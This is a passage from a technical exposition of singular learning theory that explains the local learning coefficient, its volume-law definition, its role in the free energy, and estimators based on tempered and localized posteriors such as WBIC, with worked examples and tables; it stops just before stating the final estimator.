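# Estimating the local learning coefficient from a localized tempered posterior

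## What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number defined for a single setting of a statistical model's parameters, in practice usually the weights of a trained neural network. It measures how fast the volume of nearby parameters with almost the same loss shrinks as the allowed difference in loss gets smaller. If the LLC is low, many changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The idea comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe began to develop around 2000 for models whose parameters the data do not uniquely determine.

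In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the local version of the learning coefficient (LLC) for neural networks and proposed an estimator for it. They found that image classifiers trained with higher learning rates or smaller batches had lower estimated LLCs. Hoogland and colleagues later tracked LLC estimates through the training of transformers to identify stages of development, one of the uses Kurumadani (2026) lists in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*.

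The local learning coefficient has an exact definition, but almost nobody can evaluate it for a real network. People instead report an estimate, which they get by drawing random parameters near the trained ones, averaging how much the loss rises, and rescaling the result.

### Losses, the posterior and free energy

Take n data points x_1, …, x_n that come independently from an unknown distribution q(x), and a model that gives each point a probability p(x|w), where w is a vector of d parameters. The training loss is the average negative log-likelihood,

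L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i|w),

and the population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(x|w) when x comes from q. For a network that predicts labels y from inputs x, p(y|x,w) takes the place of p(x|w). Cross-entropy already has this form, and mean squared error has it if one assumes Gaussian noise. Three parameters need separate names: w0 minimizes the population loss, ŵ is the parameter that training found, and w* is the one at which somebody wants the LLC.

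The theory is Bayesian. A prior φ(w) is a probability density over parameters, chosen before seeing data. The posterior is the updated density, proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)), where exp(−nL_n(w)) is the product of the n likelihoods. Dividing φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) by its integral over all parameters gives a proper density. That integral is the marginal likelihood, and the free energy F_n is its negative logarithm. A low free energy means that the model and prior together gave the observed data a high probability, which is why statisticians use it to choose between models. The network itself need not be trained by Bayesian methods. For a network trained by gradient descent, the posterior is a way to probe the loss around ŵ.

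### Regular and singular models

A model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. The Fisher information matrix measures how sharply the distribution responds to small changes in each parameter.

The failure occurs even in a network with one input, one hidden linear unit and one output. The network predicts y = abx plus Gaussian noise, where b is the input weight and a the output weight. Only the product ab matters, so (a, b) = (1, 6) and (2, 3) define the same distribution. The Fisher information is a constant times the matrix with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), whose determinant is zero for all weights. If y is actually pure noise, the population loss exceeds its minimum by a constant times a²b², which is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The best parameters therefore form two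 lines that cross at the origin, and no quadratic bowl resembles the loss near that point.

Singular models are the norm in machine learning. Watanabe (2012) observes in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that models with hierarchical layers or hidden variables are in general singular.

### The volume law

Let w* be a local minimum of the population loss, and take a closed ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball with L(w) − L(w*) < ε. Lau and colleagues adapt a theorem of Watanabe's to this setting. As ε goes to 0,

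V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

for exactly one rational number λ, one positive whole number m and some constant c > 0. The exponent λ, written λ(w*) when the point matters, is the LLC, and m is its multiplicity.

The loss w1² + w2² has its minimum at the origin. The parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is πε. So λ = 1, m = 1 and c = π.

The loss w1²w2⁴ also has a minimum at the origin, but it stays at zero along both axes. Work in the square where w1 and w2 lie between −1 and 1, and look at the quarter where both are positive:

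- For a fixed w2, the condition w1²w2⁴ < ε means w1 < √ε / w2².
- If w2 is below ε^(1/4), that limit exceeds 1 and every w1 qualifies. This strip has area ε^(1/4).
- For larger w2, the qualifying area is the integral of √ε / w2² from ε^(1/4) to 1, which comes to ε^(1/4) − √ε.

Adding the two pieces and multiplying by four gives V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. As ε shrinks the first term dominates, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. (The square in place of a ball affects only c.)

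The same calculation for the small network's a²b² produces a logarithm. The integral of √ε / b from √ε to 1 equals √ε · ½ log(1/ε), and the total area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

| Excess loss | V(ε) | λ | m | V at ε = 10⁻⁴ | V at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1² + w2² | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.000000031 |
| a²b² | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0041 |
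| w1²w2⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 1/4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.080 |

All three losses have two parameters. Dividing the tolerance by 10,000 divides the disc's area by 10,000, but the area of the region in the bottom row by only about 10.

For an ordinary quadratic minimum in d dimensions, the exponent is d/2. Near such a minimum the excess loss is ½(w−w*)ᵀH(w−w*), where H, the matrix of second derivatives, has positive eigenvalues h_1, …, h_d. The region where the excess loss is below ε is an ellipsoid with semi-axes √(2ε/h_i). Its volume V(ε) is proportional to the product of these d lengths, and therefore to ε^(d/2). The curvatures affect only the constant c, which is proportional to 1/√(det H). Every minimum of a regular model therefore has λ = d/2, so the LLC is the same for all of them. If an eigenvalue is zero, 1/√(det H) is infinite and the formula does not hold.

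λ cannot exceed d/2, because a smooth loss never rises faster near its minimum than some quadratic bowl, so its low-loss region is at least as large as the bowl's. If the minima form a smooth k-dimensional surface and the loss is quadratic in the remaining directions, then λ = (d − k)/2, which is why many people read 2λ as an effective dimension. Simply counting directions fails when the loss rises as the fourth power in one of them. That direction contributes 1/4, as in the last row, which is less than a quadratic direction contributes but more than a flat one does.

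Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, reports that weighting the volume by a prior leaves λ unchanged as long as the prior is positive and finite at the best parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default, fails this condition because it is zero at singularities. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates also leave λ unchanged. Multiplying the incoming weights of a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 preserves the function the network computes but changes some second derivatives a hundredfold, so measures of flatness that rely on those derivatives change too. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not, because the change of coordinates multiplies V(ε) by a factor that stays between two positive constants. They add that this invariance holds only in the limit and fails for V(ε) at any fixed ε. An estimate always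 probes the loss at some finite scale, so it may depend on the coordinates.

### Turning the loss into a product of powers

The volumes above were easy because the losses were simple. The general law rests on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, resolution of singularities. It guarantees new coordinates u, with w = g(u), in which even a badly behaved analytic loss takes a standard form. One may need several overlapping patches of coordinates, or charts, to cover the neighbourhood. In each chart the excess loss becomes a single product of powers,

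u_1^(2k_1) · u_2^(2k_2) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

and a small volume dw becomes a positive function times |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)| du. The k_j say how flat the loss is in each new direction, and the h_j say how strongly the new coordinates squeeze volume there.

With one coordinate the volume is a school integral. The condition u^(2k) < ε means u < ε^(1/(2k)), and integrating u^h up to that point gives a multiple of ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several coordinates, the product is small as soon as any one factor is small enough, so the direction that offers the most volume decides the exponent:

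λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all coordinates in all charts, and a coordinate with k_j = 0 does not count. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one chart that tie for the minimum. Because the h_j and k_j are whole numbers, λ is rational.

The loss w1²w2⁴ is already a product, so it needs no substitution. Its ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, and the smaller is the 1/4 found above. For a²b² both ratios are 1/2, and this tie produces the logarithm. The bowl w1² + w2² needs one substitution, w1 = u1 and w2 = u1u2, which turns it into u1²(1 + u2²) with volume factor |u1|. The bracket is never close to zero, so it doesn't affect the coefficient, which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives two shortcuts that confirm these values. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its coefficient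 is the sum of theirs, and when it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs.

Watanabe also works through an example from a three-parameter neural network, with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. The resolution needs four charts. One of them keeps a and b and sets c = ab(bt − 1), where t is the new third coordinate. Then ab + c equals ab²t, the loss becomes a²b⁴(1 + t²), and the volume factor is |ab²|. The ratio for a is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the ratio for b is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other chart gives a smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half the value of 3/2 for a regular three-parameter model.

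Conventions differ between papers, which matters when comparing published values. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold. Some authors write the exponents in the product as k_j instead of 2k_j, which removes the 2 from the formula without changing λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) defines the local learning coefficient as half the threshold of a set of functions that vanish together at the best parameters.

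### How λ enters the free energy

The volume law matters to statistics because the same λ and m govern the free energy. Watanabe states the result as

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + R_n,

where R_n is a random remainder that does not grow with n. The theorem requires that the log-likelihood be analytic in the parameters, along with a condition on its variance that holds whenever the data distribution is realizable, meaning that some parameter reproduces it exactly.

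A rough argument shows where the terms come from. The marginal likelihood is exp(−nL_n(w0)) times the average of exp(−n × excess loss) over the prior. That exponential is close to 1 where the excess loss is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is far above 1/n, so the average is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is about c n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of the product gives the three leading terms. This argument ignores the random gap between L_n and L, and handling that gap takes up much of the full proof.

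The term nL_n(w0) measures fit and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The term λ log n is a penalty that is larger when the good region shrinks faster, because the region then holds less prior probability. For a regular model it equals (d/2) log n, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The last term slightly reduces the total when several directions tie. With 50,000 data points, log n is about 10.8 and log log n about 2.4, so a multiplicity of 2 has the same effect as lowering λ by 0.22. That is negligible if λ is in the hundreds, but not in the toy examples above. Watanabe's review shows that λ also governs prediction, with a Bayesian prediction from n points having an average loss of about L(w0) + λ/n.

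The free energy has an expansion of the same form when the integral covers only a ball around w*. Lau and colleagues show that this local free energy is nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n − (m(w*)−1) log log n, plus a bounded remainder. The posterior can therefore concentrate around a minimum with a higher loss if its LLC is low enough. Suppose that one minimum has a loss higher by 0.001 than another but an LLC lower by 10. At n = 10,000, the higher loss adds 10 units of free energy and the lower LLC subtracts about 92, so most of the posterior is around the minimum with the higher loss. At n = 1,000,000, the figures are 1,000 and 138, so most of it is around the other minimum. The two effects are equal near n = 117,000.

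### Local and global coefficients

Watanabe's original coefficient is global, meaning that it uses the volume of low-loss parameters in the whole parameter space. It equals the smallest LLC among the global minima because the most degenerate minimum contributes the most volume as ε goes to 0.

The three-parameter network shows how far the two can differ. Its global minima are the points with c = 0 and either a = 0 or b = 0, two lines that cross at the origin. At a point on the first line, away from the origin, the loss is quadratic in two directions and flat in the third, so the LLC is 1. On the second line, with s = ab + c as a new coordinate, the loss is s² plus a multiple of b⁴, and the rule for sums gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. All these parameters compute the same function, yet their LLCs differ, and the global coefficient is 3/4. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), which studies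 a method of fine-tuning large networks through small added matrices, argues more generally that one has to examine the singularities of such a model one by one.

For a trained network, the local coefficient is usually the relevant one. Training ends at one parameter, which may be neither a global minimum nor the most degenerate of the equally good parameters, and the LLC is defined at any local minimum. The ball around that parameter must be small enough, however. A ball of radius 0.2 centred on the first line at b = 0.1 also reaches the second line, so the low-loss volume inside it eventually shrinks with exponent 3/4 instead of 1. Lau and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that w* is at least as degenerate as every equally good parameter in the ball.

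### Why the coefficient has to be estimated

The most basic obstacle is that λ depends on the unknown data distribution. Lau and colleagues give an extreme example, a regression model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 that predicts w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). If f₁ is the true function, the best parameter is w = 1 and λ = 1/2. If f₂ is true, the best parameter for the same model is w = 0, and λ = 1/16 because the excess loss grows as w¹⁶.

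Even if the distribution were known, one would still have to resolve the singularity, and the general procedure is infeasible at scale. In *Effective resolution of singularities*, Bierstone, Grigoriev and colleagues (2025) measure its complexity in levels of nested recursion and give an upper bound of the dimension plus three. Each further level includes functions that grow faster than any in the levels below, and the third already includes towers of exponentials of any fixed height. Particular singularities can be much easier than this bound, as the ones above were, but the bound gives no reason to expect the procedure to be feasible for a model with a million weights.

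Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first algorithm that finds the exact coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. For polynomials in more variables, they know of no method that avoids resolution of singularities. On a two-parameter network with cubic activations, their program took about 20 minutes at depth four and had not finished after an hour at depth five.

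Mathematicians have worked out the coefficient by hand only for special families, including certain mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) extends the linear results to ReLU units by dividing the input space into regions. For networks with one hidden layer and smooth activations, Kurumadani derives upper bounds, assuming a realizable distribution. The bound matches the known exact values when there is a single input unit, but is sometimes too high when there are two or more. For the ResNet18 image classifiers that Lau and colleagues studied, no true value is available to check an estimate against.

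The free-energy expansion gives another way to estimate λ, since λ is the coefficient of log n and the free energy depends only on the model, the prior and the training data. Computing the free energy directly takes a lot of computation, but Watanabe showed that WBIC, the average of n times the training loss over a suitably flattened posterior, has the same first two terms as the free energy, nL_n(w0) + λ log n.

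## Getting the coefficient from a tempered posterior

WBIC is an average over a tempered posterior, in which an inverse temperature β multiplies the log-likelihood. The density of the tempered posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nβL_n(w)). Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, β = 0 gives the prior, and values in between give something flatter than the posterior. Write E_β for an average over this distribution. Watanabe proved that if β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, then for large n

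E_β[nL_n(w)] ≈ nL_n(w0) + λ/β.

A sampled parameter's total training loss is therefore higher than the best parameter's by about λ/β on average, however many parameters the model has. Solving for λ gives an estimator,

λ̂ = nβ(E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w0)).

These averages are taken over the whole parameter space, so λ here is the global coefficient. Restricting the samples to a neighbourhood of w* gives the local coefficient.

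### The average without sampling noise

Suppose first that somebody knows the population loss L. Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) be the excess loss, let t = nβ, and define

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tK(w)) φ(w) dw.

The volume law determines how Z(t) shrinks as t grows. Let V(ε) be the prior probability that K(w) < ε. Integrating by parts and then substituting s = tε gives

Z(t) = ∫ t e^(−tε) V(ε) dε = ∫ e^(−s) V(s/t) ds,

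with both integrals running from 0 to infinity. For large t, V(s/t) is about c(s/t)^λ (log t − log s)^(m−1), and log s is negligible beside log t. Hence

Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1), with C = cΓ(λ+1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

Differentiating exp(−tK) with respect to t brings down a factor of −K, so the average of K is −d log Z/dt. Multiplying by t gives

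average of tK = −d log Z / d log t ≈ λ − (m−1)/log t.

Watanabe's proof evaluates the integrals of tK exp(−tK) and exp(−tK) separately and divides the first by the second. This avoids differentiating an approximation, which can give an inaccurate derivative even when the approximation is good. With s = tK, the first integrand has one more power of s than the second, so the ratio is Γ(λ+1)/Γ(λ) = λ.

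When m = 1, the prior density of the excess loss K at a small value ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and tempering multiplies it by e^(−tε). So s = tK has a density proportional to s^(λ−1) e^(−s), which is a gamma distribution with mean and variance both equal to λ.

The table shows the exact average of tK, to three decimals, for three toy losses. The prior is uniform on the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1.

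| Excess loss | λ | m | t = 100 | t = 10⁴ | t = 10⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1² + w2² | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.348 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| w1²w2⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.204 | 0.237 | 0.249 |

The middle row converges very slowly because of its multiplicity. Its average is 1/2 − 1/(log t + 1.96), which is still 10% too low at t = 10⁸. With β = 1/log n, 50,000 data points give a t of only about 4,600.

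### What noise in the training loss does

In practice one only has L_n. Let K_n(w) = L_n(w) − L_n(w0) be the excess training loss. Resolution of singularities provides coordinates in which K is a single product of powers, abbreviated u^(2k). Watanabe's theory shows that in the same coordinates

K_n = u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n,

where ξ_n is a random function with mean zero that approaches a Gaussian process as n grows. The noise fades near the best parameters, but only like the square root of the excess loss. Wherever the excess loss is below roughly 1/n, the noise is the larger of the two.

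Now put s = nβu^(2k). The exponent in the tempered posterior becomes −nβK_n, with

nβK_n = s − √(βs) ξ_n.

The important values of s are of order λ, whatever β is. At β = 1 the two terms are of similar size, so the noise changes the shape of the posterior. As β goes to 0 the second term disappears, because the flatter posterior spreads out to parameters whose excess loss is around λ/(nβ), far above the 1/n level at which the noise is similar in size to the excess loss.

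Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) turn this into a bound in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. Since √(βs)|ξ_n| is at most s/2 + βξ_n²/2, the normalizing integral with noise lies between e^(−βM/2) Z(3t/2) and e^(βM/2) Z(t/2), where M is the largest value of ξ_n². Both exponential factors tend to 1 as β goes to 0, so the noise cannot change the power of t, which is what λ measures.

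To find the size of the error, replace exp(√(βs) ξ_n) by 1 + √(βs) ξ_n in both integrals. The average of nβK_n is then

[Γ(λ+1) + √β Θ(Γ(λ+3/2) − Γ(λ+1/2))] / [Γ(λ) + √β Θ Γ(λ+1/2)],

where Θ is a weighted average of the noise over the best parameters. To first order in √β this equals λ − √β Θ Γ(λ+1/2)/(2Γ(λ)). Watanabe's main theorem states the result for β = β0/log n, with β0 any positive constant:

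E_β[nL_n(w)] = nL_n(w0) + λ log n/β0 + U_n √(λ log n/(2β0)) + O_p(1).

Here O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows, and U_n is a rescaled version of Θ that has mean zero and approaches a Gaussian variable. If the data distribution is realizable, the mean of U_n² is below 1. The theorem holds under the same conditions as the free-energy expansion.

After multiplying by β, the noise shifts λ̂ by U_n √(λβ/2). With λ = 10, n = 50,000 and β = 1/log n, the standard deviation of this shift is at most 0.68, or about 7% of λ. With a million data points it can still be as high as 0.60, because β falls only logarithmically with n.

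For some models, U_n is exactly zero. Suppose the data have true mean zero and sample mean x̄. If the model is a normal distribution with mean b and variance 1, the noise term in nK_n is −nx̄b. When x̄ is positive, this term lowers nK_n for positive b and raises it equally for negative b, so the two effects cancel to first order. If the model's mean is b² instead, the noise term is −nx̄b², which lowers nK_n for both signs of b when x̄ is positive, so the effects do not cancel.

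Watanabe generalizes this by defining the parity of a model. Parity is odd if, in each chart that attains λ and m, at least one of the coordinates that determine λ has an odd k_j and can take both signs. Odd parity makes U_n zero. Regular models have odd parity, and so does reduced-rank regression, a linear network with a narrow hidden layer. The three-parameter network with excess loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ has even parity, because the coordinate that determines λ appears to the fourth power, so k = 2.

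### Why WBIC uses 1/log n

Any constant β0 would do in the theorem above. WBIC sets β0 = 1 because this makes the average loss match the free energy. To see why, define

F_n(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

At β = 1 this is the free energy F_n. At β = 0 it is zero, because the prior integrates to 1. Its derivative is E_β[nL_n(w)], so

F_n = ∫ E_β[nL_n(w)] dβ, with β running from 0 to 1.

The free energy is thus the average loss at each inverse temperature, averaged over all inverse temperatures between 0 and 1. One can compute it by sampling at many temperatures. This requires no large-n theory, but Watanabe describes the amount of computation as huge.

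A single temperature is enough to compute F_n if one knows which to use. The second derivative of F_n(β) is minus the variance of nL_n(w) under the tempered posterior. This is negative unless L_n is constant, so the expected loss E_β[nL_n(w)] strictly decreases as β rises. By the mean value theorem, the expected loss equals its average over the interval from 0 to 1 at some point β* inside it, and this point is unique because the expected loss is strictly decreasing. That average is F_n, so E_β*[nL_n(w)] = F_n exactly, for any n.

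Its approximate value follows from two expansions. The average loss is about nL_n(w0) + λ/β, and the free energy is about nL_n(w0) + λ log n. They agree when λ/β = λ log n. The unknown λ cancels, leaving β = 1/log n. More precisely, Watanabe shows that

β* log n = 1 + U_n/√(2λ log n) + smaller terms,

which tends to 1. The logarithm also appears directly in the integral. For β between 1/n and 1 the excess is about λ/β, and integrating that gives λ log n. Below 1/n the tempered posterior hardly differs from the prior, and this stretch adds only a bounded amount.

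In practice, the best β can depend strongly on the prior, which the limit does not show. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, if the mean has a normal prior with variance v centred on the sample mean, both sides are easy to calculate and agree near β = 1/log(nv). With n = 1,000, the best β is 0.144 if v = 1 but 0.087 if v = 100, while 1/log n is 0.145 in both cases. The difference disappears only when log n is much larger than log v.

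WBIC equals BIC up to a vanishing error for regular models. For singular models, it does not reproduce the −(m−1) log log n term in the free energy, so its expected value can be off by an amount of order log log n.

Using a different β0 changes the penalty to λ log n/β0, which can change which model is chosen. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, fitted mixtures of one to four Gaussians to data from a mixture of two. WBIC was lowest for two components at β0 = 1, but it was lowest for three at β0 = 10, where the penalty is nominally a tenth as large.

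### Which temperatures recover λ

Estimating λ alone does not require matching the free energy. Elliott and colleagues prove that nβ times the average excess loss converges to λ for any sequence of β that goes to 0 while nβ goes to infinity. They say Watanabe chose the form β0/log n for the comparison with the free energy.

Their theorem concerns reinforcement learning. The loss is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, and they average over a small neighbourhood of a local minimum. But the calculation is essentially Watanabe's, and they note that it also covers ordinary likelihoods when the distribution is realizable.

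Letting β go to 0 removes the noise, and letting nβ go to infinity keeps the samples close enough to the minimum for the volume law to hold. At a given n, however, lowering β reduces the noise but also reduces nβ. With 50,000 data points, β = 1/log n gives √β = 0.30 and t = 4,600. Using β = 1/√n lowers √β to 0.067, which cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5, but t drops to 224. For the loss a²b², whose true coefficient is 0.5, the smaller t lowers the noiseless average from 0.404 to 0.364. Both choices give estimates that converge to the true coefficient, but the theorem does not establish which is closer at a particular n.

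Keeping β fixed as n grows generally gives the wrong answer. Hayashi, Kutsuna and Takamuku (2025), in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models*, use an expansion for any fixed β. Averaged over data sets, it says that

E_β[nL_n(w)] ≈ nL(w0) + λ/β − ν(β).

The singular fluctuation ν(β) is the limit, as n grows, of the expected value of (β/2) Σᵢ Var[log p(xᵢ|w)], where each variance is taken over the tempered posterior. On average, λ̂ therefore equals λ − βν(β) instead of λ.

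For the normal distribution with unknown mean, λ and ν(β) are both 1/2, so λ̂ averages (1 − β)/2. With the ordinary posterior, β = 1, the estimator averages zero because the posterior gathers around the sample mean, which fits the training data better than the true mean does. At β = 1/log n and n = 50,000, the average is 0.454, about 9% too low.

Elliott and colleagues do allow β to approach a positive limit when w* is an optimal policy. They assume that no single outcome contributes a negative loss near the optimum, so the noise vanishes as fast as the excess loss. This exception does not apply to log-likelihood ratios, because they can be positive or negative.

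### The constant bias in WBIC

The same fluctuation explains why statisticians had found in simulations that WBIC tended to overestimate the log marginal likelihood. Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, traced this bias to the term ν(1/log n). Imai reverses the sign of WBIC so that it estimates the log marginal likelihood instead of the free energy. Its expected value is then that of log p(data|w0) − λ log n, plus ν(1/log n). Since ν is positive, WBIC is on average too high compared with the first two terms.

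The correction estimates ν from the samples already drawn for WBIC and subtracts it. Imai tested this correction on two regression models for the strength of 42 radiata pine specimens, where an exact answer exists. Imai also tested it on a mixture of two Gaussians fitted to data from a single Gaussian, using 10 million draws from the prior for comparison.

| Log marginal likelihood | Comparison value | WBIC | Corrected WBIC |
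| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pine, first regression | −310.13 | −308.09 | −310.10 |
| Pine, second regression | −301.70 | −299.33 | −300.83 |
| Mixture, n = 50 | −74.32 | −73.36 | −73.90 |
| Mixture, n = 200 | −288.84 | −287.81 | −288.40 |

The correction helped in all four cases, but the theory does not guarantee an improvement. Imai proves only that corrected WBIC is an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the first two terms of the log marginal likelihood. The log marginal likelihood also contains (m−1) log log n and a bounded remainder that depends on the prior, and Imai leaves both unresolved.

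The normal example shows that the correction can make the estimate less accurate. If the prior has variance 1 and is centred on the true mean, ordinary WBIC already matches the log marginal likelihood up to a vanishing error, so subtracting ν = 1/2 introduces an error. If the prior variance is 100, WBIC is too high by about 2.3, and the correction removes 0.5 of that.

The corresponding fix for λ̂ is to add βν, estimated in the same way. This fix applies only to an estimator that subtracts L_n(w0), and w0 is unknown for a real network.

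### Two temperatures instead of a reference loss

Watanabe's paper also contains a formula that avoids L_n(w0) altogether. Take two inverse temperatures β1 and β2, both fixed multiples of 1/log n. The average losses are about nL_n(w0) + λ/β1 and nL_n(w0) + λ/β2. Subtracting one from the other removes the unknown loss, so

(E_β1[nL_n(w)] − E_β2[nL_n(w)]) / (1/β1 − 1/β2) → λ

in probability. The error shrinks like 1/√(log n). The singular fluctuation also cancels if it is about the same at both temperatures, as it is in the normal example.

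One set of samples can estimate both averages. If we weight each sample drawn at β1 by exp(−(β2 − β1)nL_n(w)), the weighted average of nL_n(w) estimates the average at β2.

As β2 approaches β1 the formula becomes a derivative, and the derivative of the average loss is minus its variance. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, therefore proposed the estimator

λ̂ = β² × (variance of nL_n(w) under the tempered posterior).

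This agrees with the gamma distribution above, in which tK has variance λ. The estimator needs one temperature and no reference loss, and Imai proves that it is consistent.

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, suggested a third option, (WBIC − nT_n)/log n. Here T_n is the training loss of the Bayesian prediction, which averages the model's probabilities over the ordinary posterior. nT_n can replace the unknown reference nL_n(w0) because the two differ by only a bounded amount. This requires a second sampling run at β = 1. From Hayashi and colleagues' expansions, the bias is about (2ν(1) − ν(1/log n) − λ)/log n, which is zero for a regular model with a realizable distribution, where all three quantities equal d/2.

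Both papers tested these estimators on a two-component mixture fitted to data from a single component, for which λ = 3/4. Imai used Gaussians with n = 1,000, and Takio and Suzuki used Poisson distributions with n = 750. The temperatures in the table are multiples of 1/log n.

| Test | Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imai | Temperatures 1 and 1.1 | 0.798 | 0.887 |
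| Imai | Temperatures 1 and 2 | 0.777 | 0.137 |
| Imai | Temperatures 1 and 11 | 0.778 | 0.088 |
| Imai | Variance | 0.764 | 0.139 |
| Takio and Suzuki | Temperatures 1 and 1.5 | 0.777 | 0.230 |
| Takio and Suzuki | Temperatures 1 and 5 | 0.773 | 0.086 |
| Takio and Suzuki | Temperatures 1 and 1,000 | 0.808 | 0.085 |
| Takio and Suzuki | Variance | 0.754 | 0.131 |
| Takio and Suzuki | WBIC minus nT_n | 0.758 | 0.066 |

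Two temperatures that are close together give a very noisy estimate, because the formula divides the sampling error by a small number. Widening the gap reduces the noise but eventually adds bias. At 1,000/log n, the second posterior is concentrated almost entirely on the parameters with the lowest training loss, so the formula subtracts a value close to the minimum of L_n, which is lower than L_n(w0).

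Imai also tested the reweighting shortcut and got much worse results. With temperatures 1 and 1.1, the mean estimate was 1.43, nearly twice the true value. Imai suspects the approximation behind the shortcut, but a numerical error seems more likely. The two temperatures are so close that the weights are almost equal, so the result should be close to the variance estimate from the same samples, which averaged 0.764. Watanabe used the same shortcut for reduced-rank regression, with temperatures 1 and 1.5, and got averages close to the known coefficients.

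The variance estimator is sensitive to extreme samples because it squares deviations. Takio and Suzuki fitted a four-component Gaussian mixture with a true coefficient of 1.25. In one run where the sampler produced some extreme values, the variance estimator returned 4.07 and theirs returned 1.59. When they added 50 artificial outliers to a chain of 4,000 samples and moved them steadily further away, the variance estimator's error grew quadratically and theirs grew linearly. The plain average in λ̂ is also linear in the sampled losses, so a few bad samples distort it less than they distort a variance.

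## Confining the posterior to one neighbourhood

The estimators above average over the whole parameter space, so they return the global coefficient. Lau and colleagues wanted the coefficient at one trained parameter. They started with a formula that is correct in the limit but that nobody can evaluate for a large network, then replaced its parts one at a time until they could use an ordinary minibatch sampler.

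### From the local free energy to the estimator

The starting point is the local free energy F_n(B_r), computed over a small ball B_r of radius r around a local minimum w*. Its two leading terms are nL_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n. Solving for λ(w*) gives what Lau and colleagues call the idealized estimator,

[F_n(B_r) − nL_n(w*)] / log n.

The idealized estimator converges to the LLC, but slowly, because the remaining terms of the free energy are divided only by log n. For example, suppose the loss is w1² + w2², for which λ = 1, with a uniform prior on a disc of radius r and no noise. For large n the numerator is log n + 2 log r, so the estimate depends on the radius even though the LLC does not. With r = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the estimate is 0.57 instead of 1.

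The free energy is also hard to compute, and keeping a sampler inside a ball makes it no easier. So Lau and colleagues drop the ball and the original prior, and use a Gaussian centred on w* instead. With an inverse temperature included, the localized tempered posterior is

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − γ|w − w*|²/2).

The localization strength γ is the precision of the Gaussian, so the Gaussian's standard deviation in each coordinate is 1/√γ. (The paper also uses γ for the radius of the ball, which is confusing because a larger precision tightens the restriction but a larger radius loosens it.) The inverse temperature multiplies the loss but not the Gaussian term.

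Cai (2026) points out in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that this Gaussian still gives every parameter some probability, so the result can be read as a local coefficient only if the samples concentrate in the intended region. Suppose another minimum lies at a distance of 5 from the intended one and has a training loss 0.01 lower. With n = 50,000 and β = 1/log n, the lower loss multiplies its relative density by e^46, while a Gaussian with γ = 1 multiplies it by only e^−12.5. If the two minima are otherwise similar, nearly all of the posterior is around the wrong one, and the estimate is about 46 too low.

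*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the estimate must be positive because w* is a local minimum of L_n. This is true if the posterior is confined to a small enough ball, but not if it is localized by a Gaussian.

The last replacement is the local WBIC, the average of nL_n(w) under the localized posterior at β = 1/log n. It estimates the local free energy with the same errors as the ordinary WBIC. It has an advantage over the free energy for estimating λ because it depends on how the normalizing integral changes with temperature, so a constant factor in that integral has no effect. In the disc example, the noiseless average gives 1.000, while the idealized estimator gave 0.57.

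Subtracting nL_n(w*) from the local WBIC and dividing by log n gives the estimator:

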